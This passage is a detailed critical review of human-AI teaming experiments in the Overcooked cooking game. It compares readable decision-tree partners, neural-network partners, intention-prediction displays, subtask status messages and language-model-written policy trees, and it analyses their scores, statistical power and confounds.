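Partners in the higher-scoring groups generally received better ratings. Paleja's thesis reports that people used more positive language about partners they scored well with. It also describes the weak black-box partner as very frustrating to work with.

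People rated the editable tree and the network about equally, with no significant difference on any scale. Paleja and colleagues find this interesting because the network teams scored higher. However, the difference in scores was significant only in Forced Coordination, where ratings did not differ between any of the groups. In Optional Collaboration, where ratings did vary, these two groups had the best scores, and their scores did not differ significantly. One would expect similar ratings if people were mainly judging the results.

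Paleja and colleagues report no comparison of workload between the groups, so it is unclear how much extra effort the editor required.

### No test of what people understood

The researchers did not give participants a SAGAT or any other test of their mental models, so the study can't show whether the people who saw a tree understood their partner better than those who didn't.

This makes the similar scores with visible and hidden trees hard to explain. People with the hidden tree may have worked out its simple rule by watching. People with the visible tree may have understood it better but been unable to use that knowledge, because understanding a partner's poor choices doesn't improve them. Some people may also have forgotten the tree or paid little attention to it.

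The researchers could have distinguished these explanations with a short quiz after the last round, showing each participant a few states of the kitchen and asking what the partner would do next. If both groups did equally well, the hidden rule was probably easy to guess. If the visible-tree group did better on the quiz but scored no higher in the game, they had trouble using what they knew. The quiz could also have shown whether people who could edit the tree understood their partner better than people who could only read it.

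### Comparing people with two scripted strategies

Paleja and colleagues wrote two strategies by hand to see what a good score looks like in Optional Collaboration, and had the computer control both cooks. In the first, each cook works alone and makes single-ingredient soups, and the team scores 306. In the second, the cooks pass ingredients across the central counter and make mixed soups, which takes extra time but raises the score by a third, to 408.

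Most of the improvement seems to come from making more valuable soups rather than more soups. A three-ingredient soup is worth 47 points if the ingredients are all the same and 67 if they are mixed, including the small rewards for useful steps. Each total is therefore equivalent to about six soups. Cooks who work separately miss out on roughly 100 points, although they are busy throughout the round.

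The FCP network averaged about 295 with its simulated partner, close to the score for working separately. People who played with it could not do much better than 306, and none of the five groups came near 408. Paleja and colleagues call this a critical negative result for partners trained by machine learning. They attribute the network's result to its tendency to work independently, and Paleja's thesis adds that the trained agents appeared to act mostly on their own.

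The comparison sets a high standard for the human teams, because both scripted cooks follow the same plan from the start and never hesitate or press the wrong key. A person has to discover a plan, carry it out, and respond to a partner that may not be following it. Even with an excellent partner, the human teams would probably still fall short of 408.

The score for working separately has the same limitation. A person and a network that score around 306 together may be working separately very efficiently, or making some mixed soups and losing time elsewhere. Paleja and colleagues don't report how many mixed soups each group served or how often the players passed each other ingredients. Those counts would show how much people cooperated with each kind of partner.

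Two further tests would make 408 easier to interpret. Pairs of people could play the same kitchen to show what human teams can achieve after four rounds, and people could play with one of the scripted cooperative cooks to show how much of the shortfall comes from the partner. It would also help to know whether the cooperative strategy fits into a tree with 16 leaves. If it does, people using the editor could have built a much stronger partner but did not do so in three attempts; if it doesn't, the editor's limits prevented them.

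## How much of the 2024 gap is the price of a readable partner

Teams with the network outscored most of the teams with a tree. The network was already a stronger player than the trees before any person joined, and this competence gap could explain most of the difference in team scores. Whether people lose points by choosing a partner they can read therefore depends partly on why the trees were weaker and whether a readable partner has to be weaker.

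### The gap in simulation

After training, Paleja and colleagues ran 50 simulated games with each partner in each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Tree | Network | Tree's shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced Coordination | 315.22 ± 14.59 | 403.16 ± 16.08 | 87.94 points (22%) |
| Optional Collaboration | 171.46 ± 18.89 | 295.02 ± 1.86 | 123.56 points (42%) |

A soup in Forced Coordination is worth about 77 points, including the small rewards for useful steps, so the tree's team made roughly four soups and the network's team five. In Optional Collaboration, the tree's team fell short by the equivalent of two or three soups.

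These percentages are only a rough guide to the agents' strength, because each agent played with a simulated partner from its own training. The tree and its partner had learned together, so they had all of training to adapt to each other. The network had trained with 96 partners, but its scores can't be averages over all of them, because a third were untrained. In Forced Coordination, an untrained cook would rarely pass anything useful, which would pull the average far below 403. On their project page, Paleja and colleagues refer to a single "synthetic training partner", presumably a capable one.

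A team's score depends on both cooks, so the bias could be in either direction. Playing with a familiar partner probably raises the tree's score. But a partner that trained with a weak tree may itself cook poorly, which would make the tree look worse than it is. The researchers could check this without recruiting participants by swapping the two simulated partners, then testing both agents with a third partner that neither had trained with.

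### What else differed between the tree and the network

Readability is only one of the differences between these partners:

| | Tree | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the policy | Yes/no tests with two or three leaves after pruning | Neural network |
| Practice partners | One, learning at the same time | 96 with fixed policies, from untrained to expert |
| Training runs | One joint run | 32 to create the practice partners, then one for the final agent |
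| Can a person read it? | Yes, if the researchers show it | No |

The difference in computing time may be large. Paleja and colleagues report about 12 hours of training per agent on a single processor core. If that applies to each of the 32 runs that produced practice partners, training the network took about 400 hours in total.

The two agents may also have received different information. The 2024 paper describes the 13 yes/no features as the input to policies in general, but Paleja's thesis describes them as the input to the readable agents. If the network also received each player's position, it could have made choices that no tree using only those features could copy.

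The practice partners probably matter more for the human results than for the simulated ones. Like the self-play agents of 2019, the tree may have been at a disadvantage with people because of its narrow training. But narrow training doesn't easily explain why the tree scored so poorly with its own training partner.

The 2024 study did not include two agents that would help separate these causes: a tree trained by fictitious co-play and a network trained with a single partner. Fictitious co-play does not require the final agent to be a network. If the tree still fell short after training with the same 96 partners, the cause would more likely be its form or the difficulty of training it.

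Paleja suggests in the thesis that the trees did worse with people partly because some users found them hard to interpret. That can't explain why the group with the hidden tree, who never had to interpret it, still scored lower than the network group in both kitchens.

### Comparisons between partners of equal strength

The network group's lead over the visible-tree group combines its lead over the hidden-tree group with any difference between the two tree groups. The lead over the hidden-tree group reflects the AI teammates' strength, training and form, while any difference between the tree groups reflects the display. Paleja and colleagues found a significant difference only between the network and hidden-tree groups, so there is no sign in the human results that showing people the tree caused the shortfall.

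The competence gap doesn't affect the comparison between visible and hidden trees. Scores did not differ detectably between the two, but Paleja's thesis gives some evidence that seeing the tree led people to rate the partner's traits as a teammate more highly (p < 0.05). The 2024 paper describes the same study but doesn't list this difference among its significant results.

Paleja also counted how many of the words people used to describe their partner were positive. In Forced Coordination, 56% were positive for the visible tree and 22% for the hidden one. For the network, it was 49%, slightly lower than for the visible tree, although the network teams scored higher. In Optional Collaboration, 24% were positive for the visible tree and 6% for the hidden one. He gives no significance test for these percentages, and each comes from only ten people.

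The editable-tree and visible-tree groups started with the same policy, so comparing them also avoids the initial gap. The result in Optional Collaboration supports the claim that people can improve a weak partner when they have an editor, but it doesn't show how much of the 2024 gap comes from using a readable partner. As Paleja notes, the editable condition gives people an extra capability, and the 2024 network offered no equivalent way to change its behaviour.

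The size of the benefit may also depend on how poor the original tree was. It scored 171 in simulation, while two scripted cooks working separately in the same kitchen score 306. Fixing an obvious fault could add many points. A partner that already scored 300 would have fewer obvious faults, and a careless edit could do more damage.

### Whether readable rules have to play worse

The "price" of a readable partner can mean the performance lost even with the best possible tree of a readable size, or the loss that arises because training didn't find that tree. Paleja and colleagues blame training. They call for better optimisation algorithms for readable models, and Paleja writes in the thesis that black-box models are easier to train.

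The size of the trained trees supports this explanation. The editor allowed up to 16 leaves, so the researchers evidently considered a tree of that size reasonable for people to work with, but training produced trees with only two and three leaves. The 22% and 42% shortfalls therefore result from using these very small trees, and a better tree could have had more leaves within the limit.

The scripted strategies also suggest that simple rules can work well, since both outscored the network and its simulated partner. The stronger trees that Zhang and colleagues obtained from a language model in 2026 suggest the same. But the scripts controlled both cooks, so their scores don't show how well one scripted cook would play with a person who was following a different plan.

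A script can also count its own steps or store its last action, whereas a small tree reacts only to the current features. With four levels of tests, the tree can check at most four of the 13 features before each decision. Paleja and colleagues outline the cooperative script but don't list its rules, so it isn't certain that a tree could reproduce the script.

An invented tree gives some idea of what would fit. Suppose the AI partner's side of the kitchen has a pot and a supply of onions, and the person passes tomatoes across the counter:

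```
Are the partner's hands empty?
  yes -> Is a soup ready?
           yes -> get a dish
           no  -> Does the pot need a tomato?
                    yes -> Is there a tomato on the counter?
                             yes -> pick up the tomato
                             no  -> get an onion
                    no  -> get an onion
  no  -> Is it holding an onion?
           yes -> Does the pot have room?
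                    yes -> Is there an onion on the counter?
                             yes -> put the onion in the pot
                             no  -> put the onion on the counter
                    no  -> put the onion on the counter
           no  -> Is it holding a tomato?
                    yes -> put the tomato in the pot
                    no  -> Is it holding a soup?
                             yes -> serve it
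                             no  -> fill the dish from the pot
```

This partner keeps an onion on the counter for the person and adds a tomato to its own pot when it can. The tree has ten leaves and four levels, which is within the editor's limits. It uses nine features, most of which describe the same kind of information as the 13 features, such as what each player is holding and what is on the counter.

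The tree may not have the feature it needs for "Does the pot need a tomato?" Paleja and colleagues say that the features include the status of the pots, but this might mean only whether a pot is full or a soup is ready. Without a feature for the pot's contents, the tree could complete a mixed soup only by chance.

Random choice would partly make up for this. If both ingredients are within reach and the partner picks each with 50% probability, the chance of three identical picks is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so three soups in four would be mixed. A mixed soup earns 67 points and a single-ingredient one 47, so the average would be 62 points, not far below the best possible. A form of the cooperative strategy therefore probably fits in a readable tree, but only a test in the game would show how well it plays. This tree could still clutter the counter with onions while a soup cooks.

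Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In his thesis, Paleja tested trees and networks in a simulation of part of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, where the agent has to join the traffic, reach its exit quickly and avoid dangerous manoeuvres. The best tree had four leaves and averaged 910.93 points over ten test drives, while the best of three networks averaged 907.11. That tree caused no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. The difference is too small to mean much, but the tree clearly wasn't much worse than the best network.

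Its leaves contained formulas, however, which the cooking partner's leaves don't. On Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task where 200 points counts as a success, trees averaged 300.5 when the formulas in their leaves could use every feature, 258.4 when they could use two, and 190.1 when they could use only one. Making the policy easier to read therefore lowered its score on that task, at least with this training method.

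This may not carry over to Overcooked, where the tree uses macro-actions and so needs much less of the fine control that landing a spacecraft requires. In their slides on the cooking study, Paleja and colleagues conclude that black-box models can do better, but they limit this conclusion to "discrete action settings", in which an agent chooses from a list of actions. They don't explain why trees should have more trouble there.

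The cooking study therefore doesn't establish that readable partners must be weaker. Some disadvantage seems likely in a game that needs many rules, because a tree must either leave some out or become harder to read. A tree that is harder to read may slow the team down rather than play worse, as apparently happened with the experts in Minecraft.

### What there is to learn from a tree with two leaves

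The trees' small size also makes it harder to judge how much seeing them helps. In Forced Coordination, someone who couldn't see the tree only had to discover which of the 13 features it tested.

An ideal observer could do this quickly. Suppose the observer knows the list of features, each leaf always gives the same action, and the features are independent and each true half of the time. Each decision then rules out about half of the remaining wrong features, so after four decisions an average of 0.75 of the original 12 are left (12 / 2⁴).

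Real players need longer because they don't have a list of features, they are busy cooking, and the tree's leaves choose randomly between actions. But they had four rounds in each kitchen to watch the partner. Several people whose partner was not readable told the researchers they had worked out its behaviour by trial and error.

People with fixed partners described acting in advance to support the partner's strategy, but that strategy limits how much this can improve the team's score.

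The competence gap therefore weakens even the comparison between seeing the tree and only watching it play, which the gap does not directly affect. A tree that plays well would probably need more tests, and these would be harder to guess by watching, so the 2024 result is weak evidence of the value of seeing the stronger trees that designers would want to use.

### What ten people per group can detect

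Small groups also make it easy to miss real differences. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people that each of two groups needs:

```
n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²
```

Here d is the difference between the groups' true averages, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group. Correcting for having to estimate the standard deviation raises this to 64.

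| True difference, in standard deviations | People needed per group | Chance of detecting it with ten per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 26 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 17 | 56% |
| 1.3 | About 10 | Just under 80% |

If scores in Forced Coordination had a standard deviation of 60 points, for example, 1.3 standard deviations would be 78 points, or about one soup. The study would then probably miss the effect of a display that helped every team earn 30 more points. It compared five groups, which gives ten possible pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons makes small differences even harder to detect.

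In Optional Collaboration, scores did not differ significantly between the editable tree and the network. Even if two groups of ten had the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would extend almost one standard deviation in each direction. The result is therefore compatible with the partners being equally good, but also with one being much better.

The averages weren't equal, either. Paleja and colleagues write that the network outperformed the editable tree in this kitchen, though not significantly, and their test statistic gives a rough idea of the margin. The test ranked all 50 best scores, with 50 as the highest, and compared the groups' average ranks:

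```
statistic = 12 × 10 / (50 × 51) × sum of (group's average rank − 25.5)²
```

The reported statistic of 29.92 means the squared differences add up to about 636. If the three lower-scoring tree groups had similar average ranks, the statistic and the reported p-values fit averages of about 17 for each, 32 for the editor group and 45 for the network group. The highest possible average for a group of ten is 45.5, so the network teams would have taken nearly all of the top ten places.

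On this estimate, the network group was about 13 ranks ahead of the editor group, which was about 15 ranks ahead of the other tree groups. Only the larger difference passed the significance threshold. A test of the editor and network groups alone would probably have found a significant difference. The estimate depends on the assumption about the three lower groups, but it is a strong reason not to treat the editable tree and the network as equally good.

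To show that two partners are practically equal, researchers need to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test whether the true difference is within that limit. If the limit is half a standard deviation, a study needs about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the partners really are equal.

### Matching partners for strength

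A study could separate the value of reading a partner's policy from the partner's strength as follows:

1. Build a stronger tree of at most 16 leaves. The researchers could write it by hand, starting from one cook's part in a scripted strategy, or train it to copy a good network.
2. Test the tree and several networks with the same set of simulated partners, none of which took part in their training. The set should include models of human play and cooks of varied skill.
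3. Choose a network with a similar average score. Saving copies throughout training would provide weaker versions to choose from, as Paleja and colleagues already did with their practice partners.
4. Check that the tree and the network also cooperate to a similar extent, for example by counting hand-offs as Biswas and colleagues did. Two partners can earn the same score when one works alone and the other passes ingredients, and people may respond to them very differently.
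5. Randomly assign people to the matched network, the hidden tree, the visible tree or the editable tree. Everyone plays the first round without seeing a policy, so the researchers can adjust for skill.

If the hidden tree and the matched network scored similarly with people, that would show the matching had worked outside simulation. The researchers could then compare the visible tree with the hidden tree to measure the effect of the display, and the editable tree with the visible tree to measure the effect of the editor.

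The partners in these four groups are matched in strength, so comparing the groups can't show how much performance teams lose by using a readable partner. Measuring that loss would require a fifth group paired with the strongest network available. The performance difference between this group and the hidden-tree group would measure the loss from using the best tree the researchers could build.

Five groups of 64 would require 320 people, compared with 50 in the 2024 study. Adjusting for first-round scores would reduce this to about 240 people, or 48 per group, if those scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the final scores.

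The experiment could need even fewer people if each person played with several partners. With the same correlation between a person's scores, about 34 people could be enough to compare two partners. But someone who has seen a tree can't forget it before playing with the hidden version, so the researchers would need several trees of equal strength with different rules. Each person could then play with one tree they had seen and another they hadn't.

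## 2024 to 2026: explaining stronger partners without showing a tree

Researchers can also keep a strong neural-network partner and explain its behavior to the person without showing a tree. One group trained a second network to predict the partner's next moves and drew the predictions on the screen. Another used a partner that chooses from a list of named subtasks, and turned its choices into short messages.

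### Predicting the partner's next three actions

The method in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* needs only records of how the partner plays, so it works with any black-box partner. Wang and colleagues built their predictor as follows:

1. They had the partner play with a copy of itself and with other trained agents, and recorded about 496,000 timesteps. They used three saved versions of each of the other agents, which earned 35%, 70% and 100% of its best reward. Unlike fictitious co-play, they left out untrained agents, because they assumed that people have at least basic skill.
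2. They trained a transformer on these records. From the last ten timesteps of a game, it estimates how likely each of the six possible actions is at each of the next three timesteps.
3. During play, the program drew the predicted actions on the kitchen map as a trail of arrows and icons.

The game ran at five timesteps per second, so three actions cover only 0.6 seconds. The arrows can show which way the partner is about to turn, but not what it will do after serving the soup. A tree of macro-actions instead shows the partner's jobs, without its routes.

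In one example from a narrow kitchen, the partner is carrying soup and can reach the serving area by two paths. The FCP agent takes the upper path, while the self-play agent takes the lower one even though the person is standing in it. A person who sees the arrows in time can step aside.

Wang and colleagues divided 87 people into three groups. One saw the trained model's predictions, one saw random predictions without knowing they were random, and one saw none. The random group served as a control, showing whether extra graphics change how people play even when they carry no information. Everyone played two 80-second games in each of five kitchens, one with a self-play agent and one with an FCP agent.

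In four of the five kitchens, teams with the trained predictor scored significantly higher than teams without one. Random predictions brought no such improvement. The partners were the same in every group, so the result suggests that information alone can raise a team's score. It is better evidence for this than the tree studies provide. The paper shows average scores only in a chart, so the size of the gain is less clear than its direction.

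The table shows how often the predictor was right about a single action when the partner played with people. Random guessing would be correct about 17% of the time.

| Kitchen | Accuracy, self-play partner | Accuracy, FCP partner | Higher team scores with the predictor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination Ring | 82% | 87% | Yes |
| Double Rings | 62% | 78% | Yes |
| Double Counters | 66% | 77% | Yes |
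| Matrix | 60% | 77% | Yes |
| Clear Division | 78% | 83% | No |

The model was more accurate in Clear Division than in three of the kitchens where it helped, so poor predictions can't explain the result there. Wang and colleagues watched recordings and found that most teams settled on an obvious split, with one player filling the pots and the other serving. Their paths hardly crossed, so there was little to coordinate. But everyone also played Clear Division last, after eight games with these agents, and may have learned to anticipate them without help.

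The same people played in every kitchen, so the four positive results aren't independent. If the group with the trained predictor happened to include better players, it could have led in several kitchens for that reason. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers assigned people to groups or mention any adjustment for skill.

The evidence about understanding is weaker because it comes from self-assessment rather than a test like SAGAT. After each game, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they could predict their teammate's intention, and those with the trained predictor gave higher ratings than either of the other groups. But a person with arrows on the screen can truthfully claim to know the partner's next move without having any mental model of the partner. Removing the arrows for a final game and asking people to predict the partner's moves would show whether they had learned anything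 lasting.

### A partner that chooses from named subtasks

HA2, the hierarchical agent in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, makes part of its decision readable. A manager network chooses a subtask, and a worker network carries it out one movement at a time. The 12 subtasks include "pick up onion from dispenser", "place onion on counter", "serve soup", and "unknown", which is used when none of the others fits.

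The worker learns first. For each practice task, the program marks the possible destinations on the worker's map, such as every pot with room for an onion. The worker earns a point for completing the right subtask and loses one for doing something else. The manager then learns which subtask to choose, using the game's normal reward. The program blocks impossible choices, such as placing an onion when the agent isn't holding one.

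Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared HA2 with single-network agents that had trained with the same kinds of practice partner. In one comparison, 24 people played with HA2 and an FCP agent, and in another, 47 people played with HA2 and a clone-trained agent. Teams with HA2 scored at least 18% higher on average in both. People preferred HA2 to the FCP agent about 65% of the time and rated it as more understandable, although they saw no messages. The FCP agent may have been easy to beat, because its practice population had 8 separately trained agents instead of the original 32. Even so, the results are evidence that a partner's decisions can include a readable step without lowering the team's score.

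A person can read which subtask HA2 chooses but not why, because its manager is a neural network. A decision tree's tests show what led to a choice and what would change it. The manager's output gives no such conditions, so nobody can check its rules for flaws before a round.

There is also no tree to edit. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues mention that someone could control the agent by biasing it towards particular subtasks, which might serve a similar purpose, but their participants could not do this.

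### How a subtask becomes a message

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used HA2 to generate explanations during play. They first showed eight graduate students every choice the manager made. The manager selects a subtask at every timestep, ten times a second in this study, and often switches even when the agent's work is going steadily. Many of these switches had no bearing on what the person should do. The students couldn't follow the messages or act on them, and reported that they concentrated on the game instead.

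The researchers then limited messages to four situations:

| Trigger | When it applies | Example of the wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | The person is on the agent's target square or within one square of its path | "Excuse me, I want to…" |
| Critical path | The subtask is essential to the next soup, such as adding the last onion | "I'll…" |
| Distance | The agent has walked a set number of squares since the last message | "I'm going to…" |
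| Subtask change | The manager has switched to a different subtask | "Now I'll…" |

The program completes the sentence with the name of the current subtask. For example, if the person is in the way while the manager's choice is "serve soup", the message is "Excuse me, I want to serve soup". When several triggers apply at once, the program chooses one by a fixed order of priority. It waits at least six seconds between messages.

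The six-second pause makes the messages manageable, but it also stops the program from correcting an outdated message. The manager makes 60 choices in that time, so a message can be out of date a tenth of a second after it appears. The predictor's arrows have an advantage here because the program keeps redrawing them as the game changes.

### Scores with text, speech and no explanation

Fernandes and Sardinha recruited 41 people and kept 38 after checking for attention and technical problems. Each played four 80-second rounds in Counter Circuit. One group received no explanations, one read them at the bottom of the screen, and one heard the same words in a computer-generated voice.

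| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125.00 | 112.86 | 116.00 |
| Points gained per round, extended abstract | 5.39 | 8.00 | 11.20 |
| Points gained per round, full version | 4.57 | 8.00 | 11.20 |

The two groups with explanations had a combined average of 114.17 points, about half a soup less than the group without them (p = 0.136). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 25 points lower with explanations to 4 points higher. The messages may have had no effect or lowered the team's score by a soup, but they are unlikely to have raised the average score by much.

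The differences in improvement were not significant either (p = 0.236 in the extended abstract and p = 0.151 in the full version). The statistics imply that the extended abstract's analysis includes 37 people and the full version's includes 38. The difference between the two versions' averages for the group without explanations is consistent with adding one person whose score fell by about six points per round, so a single participant can noticeably change the result.

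Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster. But the groups with explanations also seem to have started lower. If the reported scores are averages over the four rounds, the fitted lines run from about 118 to 132 points without explanations and from about 99 to 133 with speech, so the speech group started lower and finished about level. The messages may have hindered players at first, or the group may have had weaker players. Nobody in the groups with explanations played a first round without messages, so the data can't separate these possibilities.

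A simpler weakness of the text result is that several participants reported noticing the text only in later rounds. One, who had been watching the middle of the screen, noticed it only in the last round. Wang and colleagues put their arrows on the map, where players were already looking. This may be one reason their display helped and the text did not, although the studies also used different partners, kitchens and game speeds.

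The partner may also have been weaker than the HA2 that people played with in 2025. Fernandes and Sardinha used the original workers but trained a new manager through self-play, the method that produced inflexible partners in 2019. During training, the manager received its teammate's current subtask as an input. A human teammate doesn't provide that label, and the paper doesn't explain what replaced it. Teams with the original HA2 scored about 110 points in this kitchen in 80 seconds. Teams with the new partner scored only slightly more in the same time, even though their game ran twice as fast and gave the partner twice as many moves.

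### A sample of experienced gamers

Participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 84% played at least once a week. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that such players quickly work out how a partner behaves, so they learn little from status messages, which may disrupt their play. The Minecraft study gives this some support, since its experts built more slowly when given explanations, while its novices benefited from a status phrase.

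The new experiment had too few inexperienced players to test the idea. Its gamers also seem to have had something left to learn, since average scores rose over the four rounds in all three groups. General gaming experience is also not the same as skill at this game, which a solo round like the one in the Minecraft study would have measured more directly. The safest reading is that short status messages did not detectably help a group of mostly young, experienced gamers in one kitchen. It is still unclear whether they would help novices.

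### A weaker bond with a partner that speaks

The full version also reports working-alliance bond, measured with questions about the relationship a person feels with the agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the bond averaged 4.65 without explanations, 4.26 with text and 3.23 with speech (p = 0.003). Because the researchers tested 13 scales, they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.0038, and the result falls just below it. Bond was significantly lower with speech than in either of the other conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other.

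This conflicts with the extended abstract, which reports no significant effect on any subjective measure, with every p-value above 0.05. A stricter threshold can't explain the conflict, because a p-value of 0.003 is also significant at 0.05. Both accounts report the same number of participants and the same p-value for how humanlike the agent seemed (0.081).

The scoring of the fluency questionnaire, which contains the bond questions, may have changed between versions. The p-value for trust also differs, at 0.100 in the extended abstract and 0.780 in the full version, although the first may refer to a single question and the second to a scale. In an appendix to the full version, the researchers say they added a question of their own, which changed the numbering of several others, and list which answers they reversed before scoring. Correcting the scoring could have revealed the bond effect,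 or the earlier analysis may not have treated bond as a separate scale. The researchers don't mention the discrepancy in either version, so the later result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Fernandes and Sardinha think the effect, if it is real, arises because spoken messages sound like commitments, which the manager can't keep since it chooses again at every timestep. Some participants' comments fit this explanation. One in the text group noticed that the agent would announce one action and then do another, and began watching what it did instead of reading the messages. Another, in the speech group, expected to become more synchronised with the agent but felt that it blocked them more with every round.

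The voice is another possible cause. It came from each participant's web browser, so its quality varied, and some people may have disliked a synthetic voice interrupting them every few seconds. The researchers could test their explanation by calculating how often the agent completed the subtask it had announced, a figure they don't report. They could also give the same voice to a partner that finishes each subtask before switching to another. If the bond stayed low, broken commitments would not be the main problem.

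An earlier Overcooked experiment found no such drawback when the partner's intentions appeared on the screen. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had 60 people play 50 short games each with a planning agent, and showed half the participants what it intended to do. Those participants trusted the agent more (p = 0.028), but neither their scores (p = 0.370) nor their ratings of the working alliance differed significantly. The agent differed from HA2 both in how it made decisions and in how people received its intentions, so comparing the two experiments can't separate the effect of speech from that of unreliable messages.

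Some participants in the 2026 study wanted more than status messages. One wanted to tell the agent to act differently, and another wanted it to notice people's mistakes and suggest corrections. Fernandes and Sardinha propose a manager that commits to a subtask for longer and has a model of the human player. But *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which tested a partner driven by a language model in a real-time shared task, found that teams performed worse when messages went in both directions. Most participants also thought that verbal communication added to their burden.

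## 2026: policy trees written by a language model

The trees in the 2024 cooking study were easy to read but played badly, possibly because training had failed to find a good tree of readable size. Zhang and colleagues tried to find one with a different method, Co-π-tree (Collaboration Policy Tree). The language model GPT-4o writes the partner's rules and revises them after practice games. The finished partner follows its rules without calling GPT-4o again.

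### How the model writes and revises a tree

The policy has a prediction tree, which estimates what the other cook is doing, and an action tree, which uses that estimate to select what the AI partner does. Each tree outputs one of six macro-actions: pick up an onion, put an onion in a pot, pick up a dish, fill a dish with soup, deliver a soup, or put an object on the counter.

The program repeats these steps ten times:

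1. It sends GPT-4o the rules of the game, the six actions, the facts that the trees can test, and a few example scenes. The model writes the prediction tree.
2. It sends the prediction tree back, and the model writes an action tree to go with it.
3. The model translates both trees into one Python function. If the code crashes, the program returns the error message and asks for a repair.
4. The program plays the function with a simulated cook. Separate software, the executor, turns "pick up an onion" into steps around the kitchen. A log records each scene in words, along with the chosen action, whether it was possible, and whether the prediction was right.
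5. If the score is at least as high as the best so far, the program keeps the new tree. Otherwise it goes back to the previous one.
6. GPT-4o reads the log and writes a critique. It has to pick the single most damaging inefficiency, name the branch responsible, and describe how that branch should behave instead. The critique goes into the next round's prompt, with short summaries of earlier accepted trees and their scores.

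If several rounds pass without a better score, the program raises the model's sampling temperature from 0.4 towards a limit of 1.2, which makes its next attempts more varied.

No step needs a gradient, so hard yes/no tests don't cause the trouble they caused in reinforcement learning. The log can also help identify which rule was at fault, which isn't possible from a low score alone. For example, it might show the partner repeatedly fetching dishes when no soup was ready.

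Each critique is supposed to change only one branch. But GPT-4o writes out the whole tree again every round, and only the wording of the prompt keeps it from changing the other branches.

### One decision through both trees

Zhang and colleagues print a complete example from Cramped Room, the tight kitchen with a single pot. Its prediction tree relies mostly on what the other cook is holding. It predicts that a cook with an onion will put it in the pot, one with a dish will fill it, and one with a soup will deliver it. If the cook's hands are empty, the prediction depends on what they did last and sometimes on the state of the pot.

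The action tree is easier to follow without its repeated rules and programming labels:

```
Are the AI partner's hands empty?
  yes -> Does any pot have room?
           yes -> pick up an onion
           no  -> Is a soup ready?
                    yes -> Was the last prediction that the other cook
                           would pick up or fill a dish?
                             yes -> pick up an onion
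                             no  -> pick up a dish
                    no  -> pick up an onion
  no  -> Is it holding a dish?
           yes -> Is a soup ready?
                    yes -> fill the dish
                    no  -> Is a pot cooking?
                             yes -> put the dish on the counter
                             no  -> pick up an onion
           no  -> Is it holding an onion?
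                    yes -> Does any pot have room?
                             yes -> put the onion in the pot
                             no  -> put the onion on the counter
                    no  -> deliver the soup
```

Suppose the soup is ready, the pot has no room, the AI partner's hands are empty, and the other cook is carrying a dish towards the soup. The other cook's last completed action was picking up a dish, so the prediction is "fill the dish with soup". Given this prediction and the other conditions, the action tree has the partner pick up an onion for the next soup and leave this one to the other cook.

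The printed tree is less clear. Nine more rules follow the rule for empty hands, all for situations that it already covers. One of them has the cook pick up a dish when the other cook is about to fill a dish and no pot has room. If the program stops at the first rule that fits, the nine extra rules have no effect. If it checks every rule and uses the last one that fits, both cooks end up holding dishes.

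Zhang and colleagues describe the code as a chain of "if/elif" rules, which stops at the first match, so the onion is the more likely answer. However, they don't print the Python code for this tree. Their prompt also includes an example scene that matches this situation almost exactly, and the recommended action there is to fetch a second dish in case the other cook doesn't deliver.

Reading the tree also reveals a weakness in how the partner acts while the soup cooks. The partner picks up an onion, finds the pot full, puts the onion on the counter, and starts again. It may clutter the counter with onions or keep lifting and dropping the same one. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes similar faults in other Overcooked code written by a language model. In one case, an agent holding an onion stood idle because the pots were occupied, when it could have put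 the onion down and served a finished soup.

### What the revisions fixed

The first version of the Cramped Room tree averaged 160.0 points and the final version 186.7. These averages fit three test games each, with 24 soups before and 28 after. Zhang and colleagues list three revisions that ended up in the final tree, but it is hard to see how they produced the gain:

- The first makes the partner fetch an onion instead of a dish when a soup is ready and a pot still has room. Cramped Room has one pot, which can't be both full of soup and short of onions.
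- The second makes a partner that is holding a dish pick up an onion if no pot is cooking and no soup is ready. A cook can carry only one object, so this is impossible. The prompt for the critique forbids exactly this mistake.
- The third changes the prediction for an empty-handed cook when a soup is ready. Other rules already cover a cook who has just added an onion or delivered a soup, so the change matters almost only when the cook has just put something on a counter.

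Other changes between the two versions may have helped, and so may luck, because the program keeps the highest score from ten rounds and scores in this kitchen typically vary by about 18 points. The tests with other simulated cooks are a better guide to how well the trees play, because the program didn't use those results to choose between versions.

The second revision could even do harm. If the AI partner and the other cook both fetch a dish and the other cook takes the soup, the AI partner is left holding a dish beside an empty pot. It might stand still until the other cook has added three onions alone.

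The Python code may prevent this, because the prompt for translating the tree suggests adding a helper that replaces impossible actions with possible ones. But then the partner would do something that isn't in its tree, and a person who had read the tree would expect the wrong action. People in the 2024 study saw the policy itself, whereas the tree here is a description that a language model translated into the policy, so anyone displaying the tree would need to check that it matches the code.

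### Scores with simulated cooks

Zhang and colleagues used six simulated cooks. Five came from different ways of training neural networks, and one was cloned from human play. They built each tree with one of the six and tested it with the other five. The table gives average points in 400 timesteps for the two starting positions in each kitchen. The agents ProAgent and CausalPlan consult a language model throughout the game.

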